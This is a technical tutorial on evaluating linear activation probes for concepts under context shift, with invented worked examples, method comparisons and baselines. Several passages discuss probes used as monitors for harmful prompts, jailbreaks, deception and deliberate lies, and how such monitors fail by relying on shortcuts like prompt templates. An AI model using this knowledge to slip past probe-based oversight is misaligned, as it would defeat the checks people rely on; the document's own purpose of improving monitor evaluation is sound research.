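# How to evaluate activation probes for concepts when the context changes

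## What a concept probe is and why a new context can break it

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to predict whether a text has a given property, such as whether a request is harmful or a customer is complaining. Running it takes little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. Researchers usually fit a probe on examples from a few sources and then want to rely on it for text from elsewhere, where its accuracy can drop sharply even if it scored well on data that resemble the training data.

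### Activations, directions and their two jobs

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, which is a vector often several thousand numbers long. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes each activation by its layer, the model component that produced it and the token's position. Anyone fitting a probe has to choose all three, because even a short text yields hundreds of activations.

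The simplest way to build a probe starts from two piles of texts, positives that show the concept and negatives that lack it. Average the activations in each pile and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The vector v is a concept direction, the line in activation space along which this method places the concept. The probe scores a new activation h by taking the dot product v · h, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The choice of token and labels affects what the direction means. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) averages activations at the last token before the model's answer, and groups texts by the model's own answers because the study concerns what the model treats as valid. A monitor for harmful requests would need the true labels instead.

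A direction v can be used to measure whether a concept is present, or to steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, to try to change the output accordingly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats these two uses as separate hypotheses, following Park and colleagues (2024). Park and colleagues proved that the two agree under a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles between vectors), but only for the model's last layer. Studies of sentiment and detoxification found that both probing and steering work best in the middle layers, which the proof does not cover, so success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

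Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim such as "the model represents this concept as a direction" has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. In one of their cases, a small model that had learned the board game Othello, probe accuracy depended on the definition. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75%, while probes for whether a stone on the same board was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

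### Environments and four kinds of shift

An environment is a set of examples that share a context, such as a source, format, topic or language. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe environments as the same variables measured under different conditions. A context attribute is any property, other than the concept, that varies between environments, such as the style of a message. Directions from one dataset often fail in new environments, and *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* proposes a method named CARE to address this problem. "Fail in a new environment" can mean at least four different things, which the table illustrates with an invented probe for complaints in customer messages.

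| What changes | What stays the same | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | The right label for any given text | The training messages are short chats; the new ones are emails of several pages |
| The correlation between concept and context attribute (correlation shift) | The share of positives, and how texts look for each pairing of label and attribute | Most complaints in training are informal; in the new source most are formal |
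| The share of positives (label shift) | How complaints and other messages look | Half the training messages are complaints, against one in a hundred in live use |
| The meaning of the label (concept shift) | The texts | One firm counts a refund request as a complaint and another does not |

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines three kinds of shift, where x is the text and y is the label. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) defines correlation shift using a third variable, the attribute z. Both p(y) and p(x | y, z) stay fixed, so only the pairing of label and attribute can change.

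A change in inputs is the most familiar of these. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separate attribute values that are rare in training from values that never occur there. For the unseen values, they require the training data to include at least two other values, since a classifier trained on only one colour has no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs that its training environments cover. Practical examples include long documents and conversations of many turns, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with both.

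Correlation shift harms a probe that relies on a shortcut instead of the concept. A shortcut is a context attribute that predicts the label in training. The standard example, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also uses, is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on these photographs by using the background.

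Concept shift is different because a probe may score low without being flawed. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) give the example of pneumonia diagnoses from several hospitals. If the hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the same X-ray can correctly receive different labels, and in general no representation of the image makes the label independent of the hospital. When a probe scores low in a new environment, it is worth checking whether the annotators there meant the same thing by the label before blaming the probe.

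Real changes of source usually mix these kinds of shift, and the definitions overlap. If the text alone determines whether a message is a complaint, then a correlation shift is formally also a covariate shift. The distinctions still matter in practice because methods perform differently under different kinds of shift. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models with 19 methods and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. An evaluation is hard to interpret when the kind of shift is not identified, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found that in a growing share of studies, researchers claimed to test generalisation without considering how their test data related to their training data.

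### A two-coordinate example

An invented, simplified version of the complaint probe makes the arithmetic short. The label y is +1 for a complaint and −1 for any other message. The style s is +1 for informal and −1 for formal. Each activation has two coordinates. The first has mean y and the second has mean 2s, so style moves the activation twice as far as the concept does. Half of the messages are complaints.

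In the training data, style matches the label 90% of the time, so the average of s among complaints is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The mean activation is therefore (1, 1.6) for complaints and (−1, −1.6) for other messages. The simple method returns the difference between these means, (2, 3.2), as the concept direction, which points more towards style than towards complaints.

Now take an environment where style matches the label only 10% of the time. The difference of class means there is (2, −3.2). Projected onto the direction from training, the separation between the classes is

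2 × 2 + 3.2 × (−3.2) = −6.24

against 14.24 in training. The sign has flipped: the average complaint now scores lower than the average non-complaint, and the probe ranks the classes backwards. The direction (1, 0), which ignores style, keeps a separation of 2 in both environments.

Sorting the messages into groups makes the cause visible.

| Group (invented) | Mean score along (2, 3.2) | Share in training | Share in the new environment |
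|---|---|---|---|
| Informal complaint | 8.4 | 45% | 5% |
| Formal complaint | −4.4 | 5% | 45% |
| Informal, no complaint | 4.4 | 5% | 45% |
| Formal, no complaint | −8.4 | 45% | 5% |

Each group's score is unchanged. With a threshold at zero, the probe already misclassified the average formal complaint and the average informal non-complaint in the training data, but these groups made up only a tenth of it.

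A random test split preserves those shares. If we shuffle the training messages and set a fifth aside, style still matches the label in about 90% of the messages set aside. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated accuracy. A random split can also lead us to choose the wrong probe. Suppose each coordinate carries independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. On a random split, the shortcut direction (2, 3.2) then gets about 90% of messages right and (1, 0) gets 84%, so we would choose the shortcut. In the new environment, the shortcut gets 21% right and (1, 0) still gets 84%.

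Arjovsky and colleagues found much the same pattern using real images and a trained network. They assigned handwritten digits to two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random so that the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test images. A network trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for the digit and one for the colour, and the predictor fitted to the pooled data is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation flips.

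The standard MNIST digit data shows how shuffling can hide these problems. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's creators mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This makes the two sets more alike but, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, discards information about what is stable from one writer to the next. The accuracy of language-model probes can vary far more across datasets than ordinary cross-validation suggests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation.

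### Scores, thresholds and errors

A probe's accuracy depends on the threshold, and so do the two error rates behind it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the probe flags. The miss rate is the share of positives that it fails to flag, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that it does flag. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the miss rate. Researchers therefore often report TPR at a fixed FPR, for example the share of positives the probe flags when the threshold is set so that it flags 1% of negatives.

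AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and anything below 0.5 means positives tend to score lower than negatives. In the invented example, with the same noise, the shortcut direction has an AUROC of 0.95 in training and 0.19 after the flip, while the direction (1, 0) has 0.92 in both.

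A probe's ranking can remain useful after a context shift that makes its old threshold unusable. In a hypothetical third environment, every message is informal. Complaints score 8.4 on average and other messages 4.4, so the shortcut direction still tends to rank complaints higher, with an AUROC of 0.77. At the old threshold of zero, however, it flags 88% of the messages that contain no complaint.

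Label shift doesn't change a probe's AUROC, TPR or FPR, but it changes how often the probe's flags are correct. At a threshold of zero, the shortcut probe catches 90% of complaints in training, with an FPR of 10%. If complaints fall from half of all messages to 1%, then out of 10,000 messages the probe correctly flags 90 and raises 990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is a real complaint.

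AUROC also can't be computed unless a dataset contains both classes. Only 7 of the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* contain both malicious and benign prompts, so each of the others yields either a true positive rate or a false positive rate, but not both.

### What an evaluation may claim

"The probe generalises" can stand for several claims, and data that test one of them may be useless for another.

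The most modest claim is that the probe works in new contexts of a known kind, for example that a probe fitted on messages from some retailers will work as well, on average, on messages from other retailers. Slavutsky and Blei formalise this by treating environments (here, retailers) as random draws from a population and minimising the average risk over that population. The held-out data must then be whole environments from the same population, so a thousand extra messages from one retailer are no substitute for messages from a second.

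To support the stronger claim that a probe works in a new kind of context, the evaluator has to hold out every dataset of that kind. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares this procedure with holding out one dataset at a time, using probes that detect malicious prompts. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when single datasets were held out, but 44.6% when all the harmful-request datasets were held out together. The two harmful-request datasets lie close together in activation space, so when only one was held out, the probe had trained on data very similar to the test data. For jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), holding out the whole kind lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. How much the choice of procedure matters evidently depends on how similar the datasets within a kind are.

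Some uses of a probe require a claim about the worst context. Arjovsky and colleagues write the goal as the maximum risk over all environments, including ones nobody has observed. No finite test can cover all of these, so an evaluator can only specify a set of environments, deliberately include hard cases such as a reversed correlation, and look for the worst result. Average accuracy can hide a bad worst case. In an invented example with ten environments, nine like the training data and one with the correlation reversed, the shortcut direction averages 83% accuracy and (1, 0) averages 84%, but their worst scores are 21% and 84%.

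Finally, the claim may be that intervening along the direction changes the model's behaviour. Testing this requires intervening on prompts from new contexts and measuring the output. Labelled activations cannot test it, however varied their sources. Varying the contexts matters here too. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computes the direction that most promotes a concept at each position and layer, using eight neutral contexts per concept. In early layers these directions are nearly orthogonal from one context to the next, and a direction carried over to another context keeps only 10–40% of its alignment.

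The format of the test prompts can change which method looks better. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka and Rosenbusch, 2026) compares two vectors that both combine the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Function vectors use the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, while concept vectors use heads that encode the concept consistently across input formats. Function vectors steer best when the extraction and steering prompts share a format, but concept vectors carry over better when the question type changes. An evaluator who extracted both vectors from open-ended questions and steered only on open-ended questions would pick the function vector and miss its weakness on multiple-choice ones.

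## Choosing the methods to compare and the baselines

Methods for finding a concept direction differ mainly in what they assume will stay the same when the context changes. If every method makes the same assumption, they will tend to fail in the same environments, and we will learn little from comparing them. A useful comparison includes methods that make different assumptions, along with baselines that ignore activations or use them in a deliberately meaningless way.

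### Difference of means and logistic regression

The difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, requires choosing only the layer and the token position. It picks up every property whose average differs between positives and negatives, weighted by how far that property moves the activation. So it transfers only if context attributes are balanced across the classes, barely move the activation, or keep roughly the same correlation with the label. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) finds this mixing in real models by splitting such vectors into components. A vector for unsafe content contained rejection directions, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

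Logistic regression instead chooses weights w and an intercept b that predict the labels of individual examples. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use a version with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and xᵢ is a standardised activation: subtract each coordinate's training mean, then divide by its training standard deviation. The penalty is needed because activations have thousands of coordinates and labelled datasets are often small, so some set of weights usually separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, scaling those weights up would lower the loss forever. RAPTOR picks the λ with the highest validation accuracy, refits on the training and validation data together, and converts the weights back to the original activation space. The normalised result is the concept direction.

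The choice of λ also affects the probe's direction. If the classes are balanced and λ is very large, the direction is along the difference of means of the standardised activations. As λ approaches zero on separable data, the solution approaches the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible.

Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR on 36 combinations of six models and six datasets. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, it averaged 86.6%, about four points above the difference of means and three above logistic regression with a fixed λ. But they split each dataset at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work in new contexts. They also measured how stable each direction was by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the training data and refitting. A direction can pass this test and still be wrong, as the invented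 complaint example shows. Any large random subset of its training messages gives a difference of means close to (2, 3.2), which reverses in the new environment every time.

Logistic regression assumes that the relation between activation and label, p(y | x), stays the same in the new context. This is reasonable under a mild covariate shift, but it doesn't prevent the probe from learning a shortcut, since using any feature that predicts the training labels can lower the loss.

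### Whitening before fitting

The ridge penalty makes some shortcuts especially attractive. On a coordinate with a large spread, a small weight is enough to change the score a lot, so the penalty hardly discourages using it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make this precise with the covariance matrix of the activations. Let the columns of U be its eigenvectors, the directions along which the activations vary independently, and let D be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues d₁, d₂, …, the variances along them. Whitening replaces each centred activation x with

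z = D^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

so that every direction has variance 1. Weights w on the original activations correspond to weights u = D^(1/2) Uᵀ w on the whitened ones, and the penalty ‖w‖² equals Σ uₖ²/dₖ. A direction with variance 100 therefore costs a hundredth as much as one with variance 1. Fitting on z with the penalty ‖u‖² removes that discount.

Standardising, as RAPTOR does, gives every coordinate the same variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates. Some directions therefore still vary much more than others, so standardising is not a substitute for whitening.

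The complaint example shows how far whitening can help. In the environment where style matches the label 90% of the time, the complaint coordinate has variance 2, the style coordinate has variance 5, and their covariance is 1.6. Taking the difference of means after whitening and converting back to the original coordinates gives

Σ⁻¹(2, 3.2) ∝ (1, 0.66)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The unwhitened direction gives style 1.6 times the weight of the concept; this one gives it two-thirds of the weight. Accuracy is 92% in training and 45% after the correlation flips, against 90% and 21% without whitening. Whitening reduces the damage here, but the probe is still worse than a coin toss.

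Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard benchmarks. Waterbirds is the bird example from before, with the background as the shortcut. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the label is the logical relation between the sentences and the shortcut is a negation word in the second one. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any pairing of label and shortcut. On Waterbirds, whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardising, which implies that standardising lowered it. Whitening also raised it on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

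The gains came from image models, and there were none on the text benchmark, which used activations from the language model BERT. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it to judge the logical relation. Whitening relies on shortcuts varying more than the concept does. If the concept is a high-variance feature, whitening makes it harder for a classifier to use. Whitening can also inflate noise when there are few examples, because the smallest variances are hard to estimate. Holstege and colleagues limit this with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances. Whitening takes little compute and needs no extra labels, so an evaluator can run each linear method with and without it.

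### Subspaces, kernels and sparse features

If refitting on new data gives a somewhat different direction each time, it may be better to keep all the directions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do this with the Gaussian Concept Subspace in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. For each concept, they generated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts with GPT-4o. They then drew 1,000 of each at random and fitted a logistic regression, repeating this 1,000 times to get 1,000 weight vectors. The method records the mean and variance of each coordinate across these vectors and samples new concept vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

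These vectors differ because each was fit on a different random sample of texts. All the texts come from the same generator and pool, so the spread among the vectors contains no information about other contexts. The method will only be robust to a shift if the variation between random samples happens to resemble the variation between environments. An evaluator who has several environments could instead fit one vector in each and compare them.

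Recursive Feature Machines allow the concept to depend on the activation in a nonlinear way. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit a predictor f by kernel ridge regression, which bases its prediction for an activation on the training examples most similar to it. Their measure of similarity is

K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)))

where L is a bandwidth and M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix. After each fit, the method replaces it with

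M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

which is large along directions where a small change in the activation changes the prediction most. After several rounds, the top eigenvectors of M serve as concept directions. Like logistic regression, the procedure has no means of telling a concept from a shortcut, since a predictor that relies on style will have its steepest gradients along style.

One result from Beaglehole and colleagues bears on transfer. They learned directions for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a model) in answers to questions, then used them on a more general set of responses from the same benchmark. With one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the Recursive Feature Machine on the original task (92.8% against 91.6%) but lower on the general task (71.0% against 82.0%). Someone comparing the methods only on the original task would have picked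 the one that transferred worse. Part of the gap on the general task may come from the logistic probe's threshold, because its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of positives caught) fell to 0.24, which suggests that it flagged too few hallucinations. The study also lists training examples for the general task, so the final classifier may have used labels from that task.

Sparse autoencoders promise a different kind of robustness. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "latents" out of many thousands, and each latent ideally stands for one recognisable feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, build probes from them by computing, for each latent j,

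|mean of zⱼ over positives − mean of zⱼ over negatives|

where zⱼ is the latent's value. They keep the k latents with the largest differences (16 or 128 in the main experiments) and fit a logistic regression on those. The hope is that a latent for the concept will respond to the concept in any context.

Their comparison covers 113 binary classification tasks, mainly on the model Gemma-2-9B. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the probe with the best validation AUROC for each task, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus sparse-autoencoder probes. The sparse-autoencoder probes had the best validation AUROC on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Results were no better with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels.

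To test covariate shift, they used eight tasks with altered test sets, and ordinary logistic regression again did better overall. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation. It did not respond to the French phrase, so it had detected the English expression rather than the concept. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant helped a little on two of three tasks but recovered only a small part of the loss, so the main problem was that the relevant latents failed to transfer.

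### Methods that use environment labels

None of the methods so far uses information about which environment an example came from, but that information can reveal a shortcut. In the complaint example, suppose we have two training environments of equal size, and style matches the label 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The first gives the same difference of class means as before, (2, 3.2). In the second, the average of s among complaints is 0.6, so the difference is (2, 2.4).

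The complaint coordinate is 2 in both vectors, and only the style coordinate changes. Subtracting one vector from the other gives (0, 0.8), which points along the style axis. If we remove the style component from either vector, we get (2, 0), a direction that doesn't depend on style.

Pooling the two environments throws this information away. The pooled difference of means is (2, 2.8), and where style matches the label only 10% of the time, the separation between the classes is

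2 × 2 + 2.8 × (−3.2) = −4.96

so the probe still ranks them backwards. With the same noise as before, the accuracies are as follows.

| Direction fitted on both environments (invented) | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy at 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (2, 2.8) | 86% | 23% |
| Difference of means after whitening, (1, 0.46) | 89% | 57% |
| Environment difference removed, (1, 0) | 84% | 84% |

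The subtraction works only if the correlation between style and label differs between environments. If style matched the label 90% of the time in both, the vectors would be identical and subtracting them would not identify style as the shortcut. With E environments there are at most E − 1 independent differences, so the method can remove at most E − 1 attribute directions. Noise is a more serious obstacle. Suppose activations have 4,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and each environment has 100 complaints and 100 other messages. The noise in the subtracted vector then has a length of about 12.6, compared with 0.8 for the real style difference. Practical methods need a way to avoid treating that noise as context.

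Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The best weight on style is higher in the 90% environment than in the 80% one, so no single weight on style is optimal in both. A representation containing only the complaint coordinate meets the condition. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows if rescaling the classifier's scores would lower the loss in any one environment.

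The invariance penalty often has little effect on a linear probe with thousands of coordinates, because such a probe can classify every training example correctly with high confidence, even if it relies on the shortcut. The loss in each environment is then close to zero, and rescaling the scores can hardly reduce it. Yoshida (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, reports improvements over earlier variants of the penalty, including in models with more parameters than the data can determine. *CARE* (2026), a paper on predicting the behaviour of road users, cautions that training with an invariance penalty does not prove that the result contains only invariant factors, which is also true for probes.

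*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, presents an unrelated method for language models that is also called CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction). The method splits a concept into an invariant direction, shared by all environments, and environment-specific directions that capture how the concept varies with context. The researchers tested it on subject-verb agreement and harmful prompts, using datasets in which they varied how strongly the label correlated with an attribute of the environment. They report robust performance under shift for both measurement and intervention. A fitted model is also meant to show whether a concept has one unified representation or needs several directions.

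Only CARE's invariant direction has a clear use in a held-out environment. The environment-specific directions describe the training environments, and it is unclear which of them, if any, suits a new one. Before testing, an evaluator who includes CARE should therefore decide which of its components will produce the score.

Whether an invariant direction exists may depend on the concept and the intended use. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) gives some support for invariance. It separates activations into an invariant part and a nuisance part, then replaces the invariant part with one from a text with a different meaning. This changed the model's output far more than altering the nuisance part did. However, the context-dependent directions in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* have cosine similarities below 0.2 with one another, even at later layers. This evidence concerns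 steering rather than detection, but it is still a reason to include a method that allows several directions in the comparison.

### What each baseline rules out

A high score in a held-out environment can have dull explanations, and each baseline tests one of them.

A text-only classifier, such as logistic regression on word counts and punctuation, shows whether the test needs activations. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection is to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier given only the final character would have exposed this. The text-only baseline also helps check the held-out environment. If it scores as well there as in training, its surface cues still work, so the environment is a weak test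 of whether a probe depends on them.

Prompting a language model tests whether reading the text is enough to detect the concept. The evaluator gives a model the definition of a complaint, shows it the message and asks for a judgement. In the hallucination experiments of Beaglehole and colleagues, the logistic probe scored 92.8% on the original task, whose data it was built for, while prompting Llama-3.1-8B scored only 60.0%. On the general task, the probe scored 71.0% and the prompted model 76.8%.

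Two other sources support the same conclusion. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a shared task with a deliberate distribution shift. A classifier based on the agreement between two prompted models reached an F1 score of 0.85, and one based on 30 engineered features reached 0.69. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a competition to detect deception by language models, reports that monitors using only the text did much better than expected. At the start, one of these monitors already had a nearly perfect score on one of the two validation sets. Probes worked fairly well within single scenarios but could respond to irrelevant signals outside their training data.

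Probes can still be useful, because they take much less compute to run and may capture information that the text does not contain. An evaluator can test for this extra information by combining the probe's score with the prompted model's and measuring the gain over the prompted model alone. If there is no gain, the probe may still be worth using to save compute, but that is a different claim from saying that it adds information.

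A random direction shows how much of a score comes from the selection procedure. On a test set of 50 complaints and 50 other messages, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If we try a random direction at each of 40 layers and report the best test result, we can expect an AUROC of about 0.63, assuming the layers are independent. The evaluator should draw many random directions and pass each through the same steps as the real method, including the choice of sign, threshold and layer. Random directions of the same length are a similar baseline for steering, since adding any sufficiently large vector may change the output.

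A control task tests whether the probe could have learned almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising and memorising words. They define selectivity as

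accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and this quantity is best called control-task selectivity, because selectivity also has a separate meaning for interventions. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the network can memorise far more.

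*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such controls but objects to this design. The control gives "love" the same label in every context, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The ideal model for the control is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike the linguistic one.

For a concept that belongs to a whole message, assigning fixed labels to words makes little sense, and the control should match the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning will rescue a direct answer. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position,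 which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

We can apply the same idea to complaints by shuffling the labels separately within the informal and formal messages, so that style still matches the label 90% of the time. In the invented example, a difference of means fitted to these shuffled labels predicts them with 89% accuracy, compared with 90% for the real probe. The real probe's control-task selectivity is therefore under two points, and style alone is enough to reach nearly the same accuracy. If we had shuffled all the labels together, the control would have scored 50%, and a selectivity of 40 points would have made the shortcut probe look excellent.

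### Giving every method the same chance

Published comparisons often change several things at once. Data, layers, tuning and access to environment labels should be the same for every method, or any differences should at least be reported.

Methods vary widely in how much data they need. The Gaussian Concept Subspace experiments used 10,000 generated texts per concept, while Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts for some concepts. Each method should receive the same examples, including any generated ones. If a method is said to need few examples, evaluators can run a second comparison on a smaller set.

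The choice of layers can matter more than the choice of method, so every method should get the same layers. In the hallucination transfer test, the Recursive Feature Machine's 82.0% and logistic regression's 71.0% came from the best single layer. When Beaglehole and colleagues combined all layers, the scores rose to 83.7% and 81.8%. Comparing the all-layer Recursive Feature Machine with single-layer logistic regression would suggest an advantage of almost 13 points, but the advantage is only about two points when both use all layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, find that intermediate layers often generalise better than the last ones, so the shared set should include them. Methods should also have access to the same token positions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes with access to every token beat last-token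 baselines on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

Comparing methods at the same layer can still favour one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which may have given those probes a slight advantage.

One method can appear better than another because it was tuned more. RAPTOR beat the Gaussian Concept Subspace by 1.75 points on average, but its λ was tuned for every model, layer and dataset, while the original Gaussian method fixes λ at 1. In the same study, tuning λ alone improved ordinary logistic regression by about three points. RAPTOR's lead may therefore come more from tuning than from using one direction instead of a distribution. A simple rule is to try the same number of settings for each method, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with ten for each of their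 ordinary methods. For methods with more settings to tune, a limit on total computing time may be fairer.

Environment labels are extra information, so a method that uses them should beat simple methods that also use them. Logistic regression, for example, can use them to choose λ by its score in environments left out of the fit. The evaluator should also distinguish environment labels, such as the retailer a message came from, from attribute labels, such as whether the message is informal, because attribute labels are much more powerful. If we know each message's style, we can sample equal numbers of informal and formal messages within each class, and the difference of means on that sample is (2, 0). A more sophisticated method that needs style labels has to be compared with this simple baseline.

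## Building environments whose contexts differ

After choosing the methods, the evaluator needs environments that can reveal differences between them. The first step is to list the context attributes, such as style, that could change once the probe is in use.

### Choosing which attributes to vary

| Context attribute | A change the complaint probe might meet (invented) | Usual way to produce it |
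|---|---|---|
| Topic | From phone contracts to hotel bookings | Another dataset |
| Format | From chats to web forms | Another dataset or rewriting |
| Language | From English to Spanish | Another dataset or translation |
| Length | From two lines to several pages | Another dataset |
| Number of turns | From single messages to a complaint in the fifth turn | Another dataset |
| Source | From one retailer to another | Another dataset |
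| Style | From informal to formal | Resampling or rewriting |
| Model version | From one release of the model to the next | Running the same messages through the new model |

For a steering test, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) belongs on the list too.

Changing the model version differs from the other context changes because the text stays the same while the activations change. After a light update, an evaluator can still apply the old direction to the new activations. With a different model this may be impossible, since the activations can have a different number of coordinates. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, avoids this problem by giving every model the same 48 neutral "anchor" prompts and describing each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for those prompts.

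Eight attributes with two values each give 256 combinations, far too many to test. An evaluator can shorten the list by identifying which attributes will change in use and by tabulating each one against the label in the training data. An attribute that predicts the label in that data is a possible shortcut for the probe, so the test has to vary it.

One of Nyoma's experiments left such an attribute unchanged. It tested whether a probe for deliberate lies transfers across topics. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave an honest answer and a lie for each of 12 facts from geography, 12 from science and 12 from history. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six pairings. However, every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A classifier that only looked for the game's opening words would also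 have scored 1.000. This shortcut still worked when the topic changed, so, as Nyoma acknowledges, the scores don't show whether the probes detected lies or the prompt template.

A later experiment in the same work changed the template by asking the model to bluff. Probes trained on one model family and tested on another averaged 0.933 when the fiction template stayed the same and 0.821 when the template also changed. These two scores can be compared with each other but not with the 1.000, because these probes used the anchor similarities. The template evidently accounted for part of the performance, but not all of it.

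Changing one attribute at a time helps locate a weakness, but in real changes of context, several attributes change at once. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested a probe that helps detect a model's wrong answers. Their prompts assigned tasks to named entities, added distracting text and then asked for one entity's task. The probe decoded the task from the activations, and the researchers treated a mismatch with the model's answer as a sign of error. They fitted the probe once, froze it and tested it under three single shifts and two combined ones. Their score was the probe's AUROC minus that of the model's own confidence. The second column shows the average of their figures for the six models.

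| Condition | Mean gain in AUROC | Models with a gain | Gain for OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.120 | 6 of 6 | 0.018 |
| New vocabulary | 0.110 | 6 of 6 | 0.039 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 6 of 6 | 0.032 |
| New amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 | 0.085 |
| New vocabulary and prose | 0.074 | 5 of 6 | −0.081 |
| New amount and prose | 0.073 | 5 of 6 | −0.149 |

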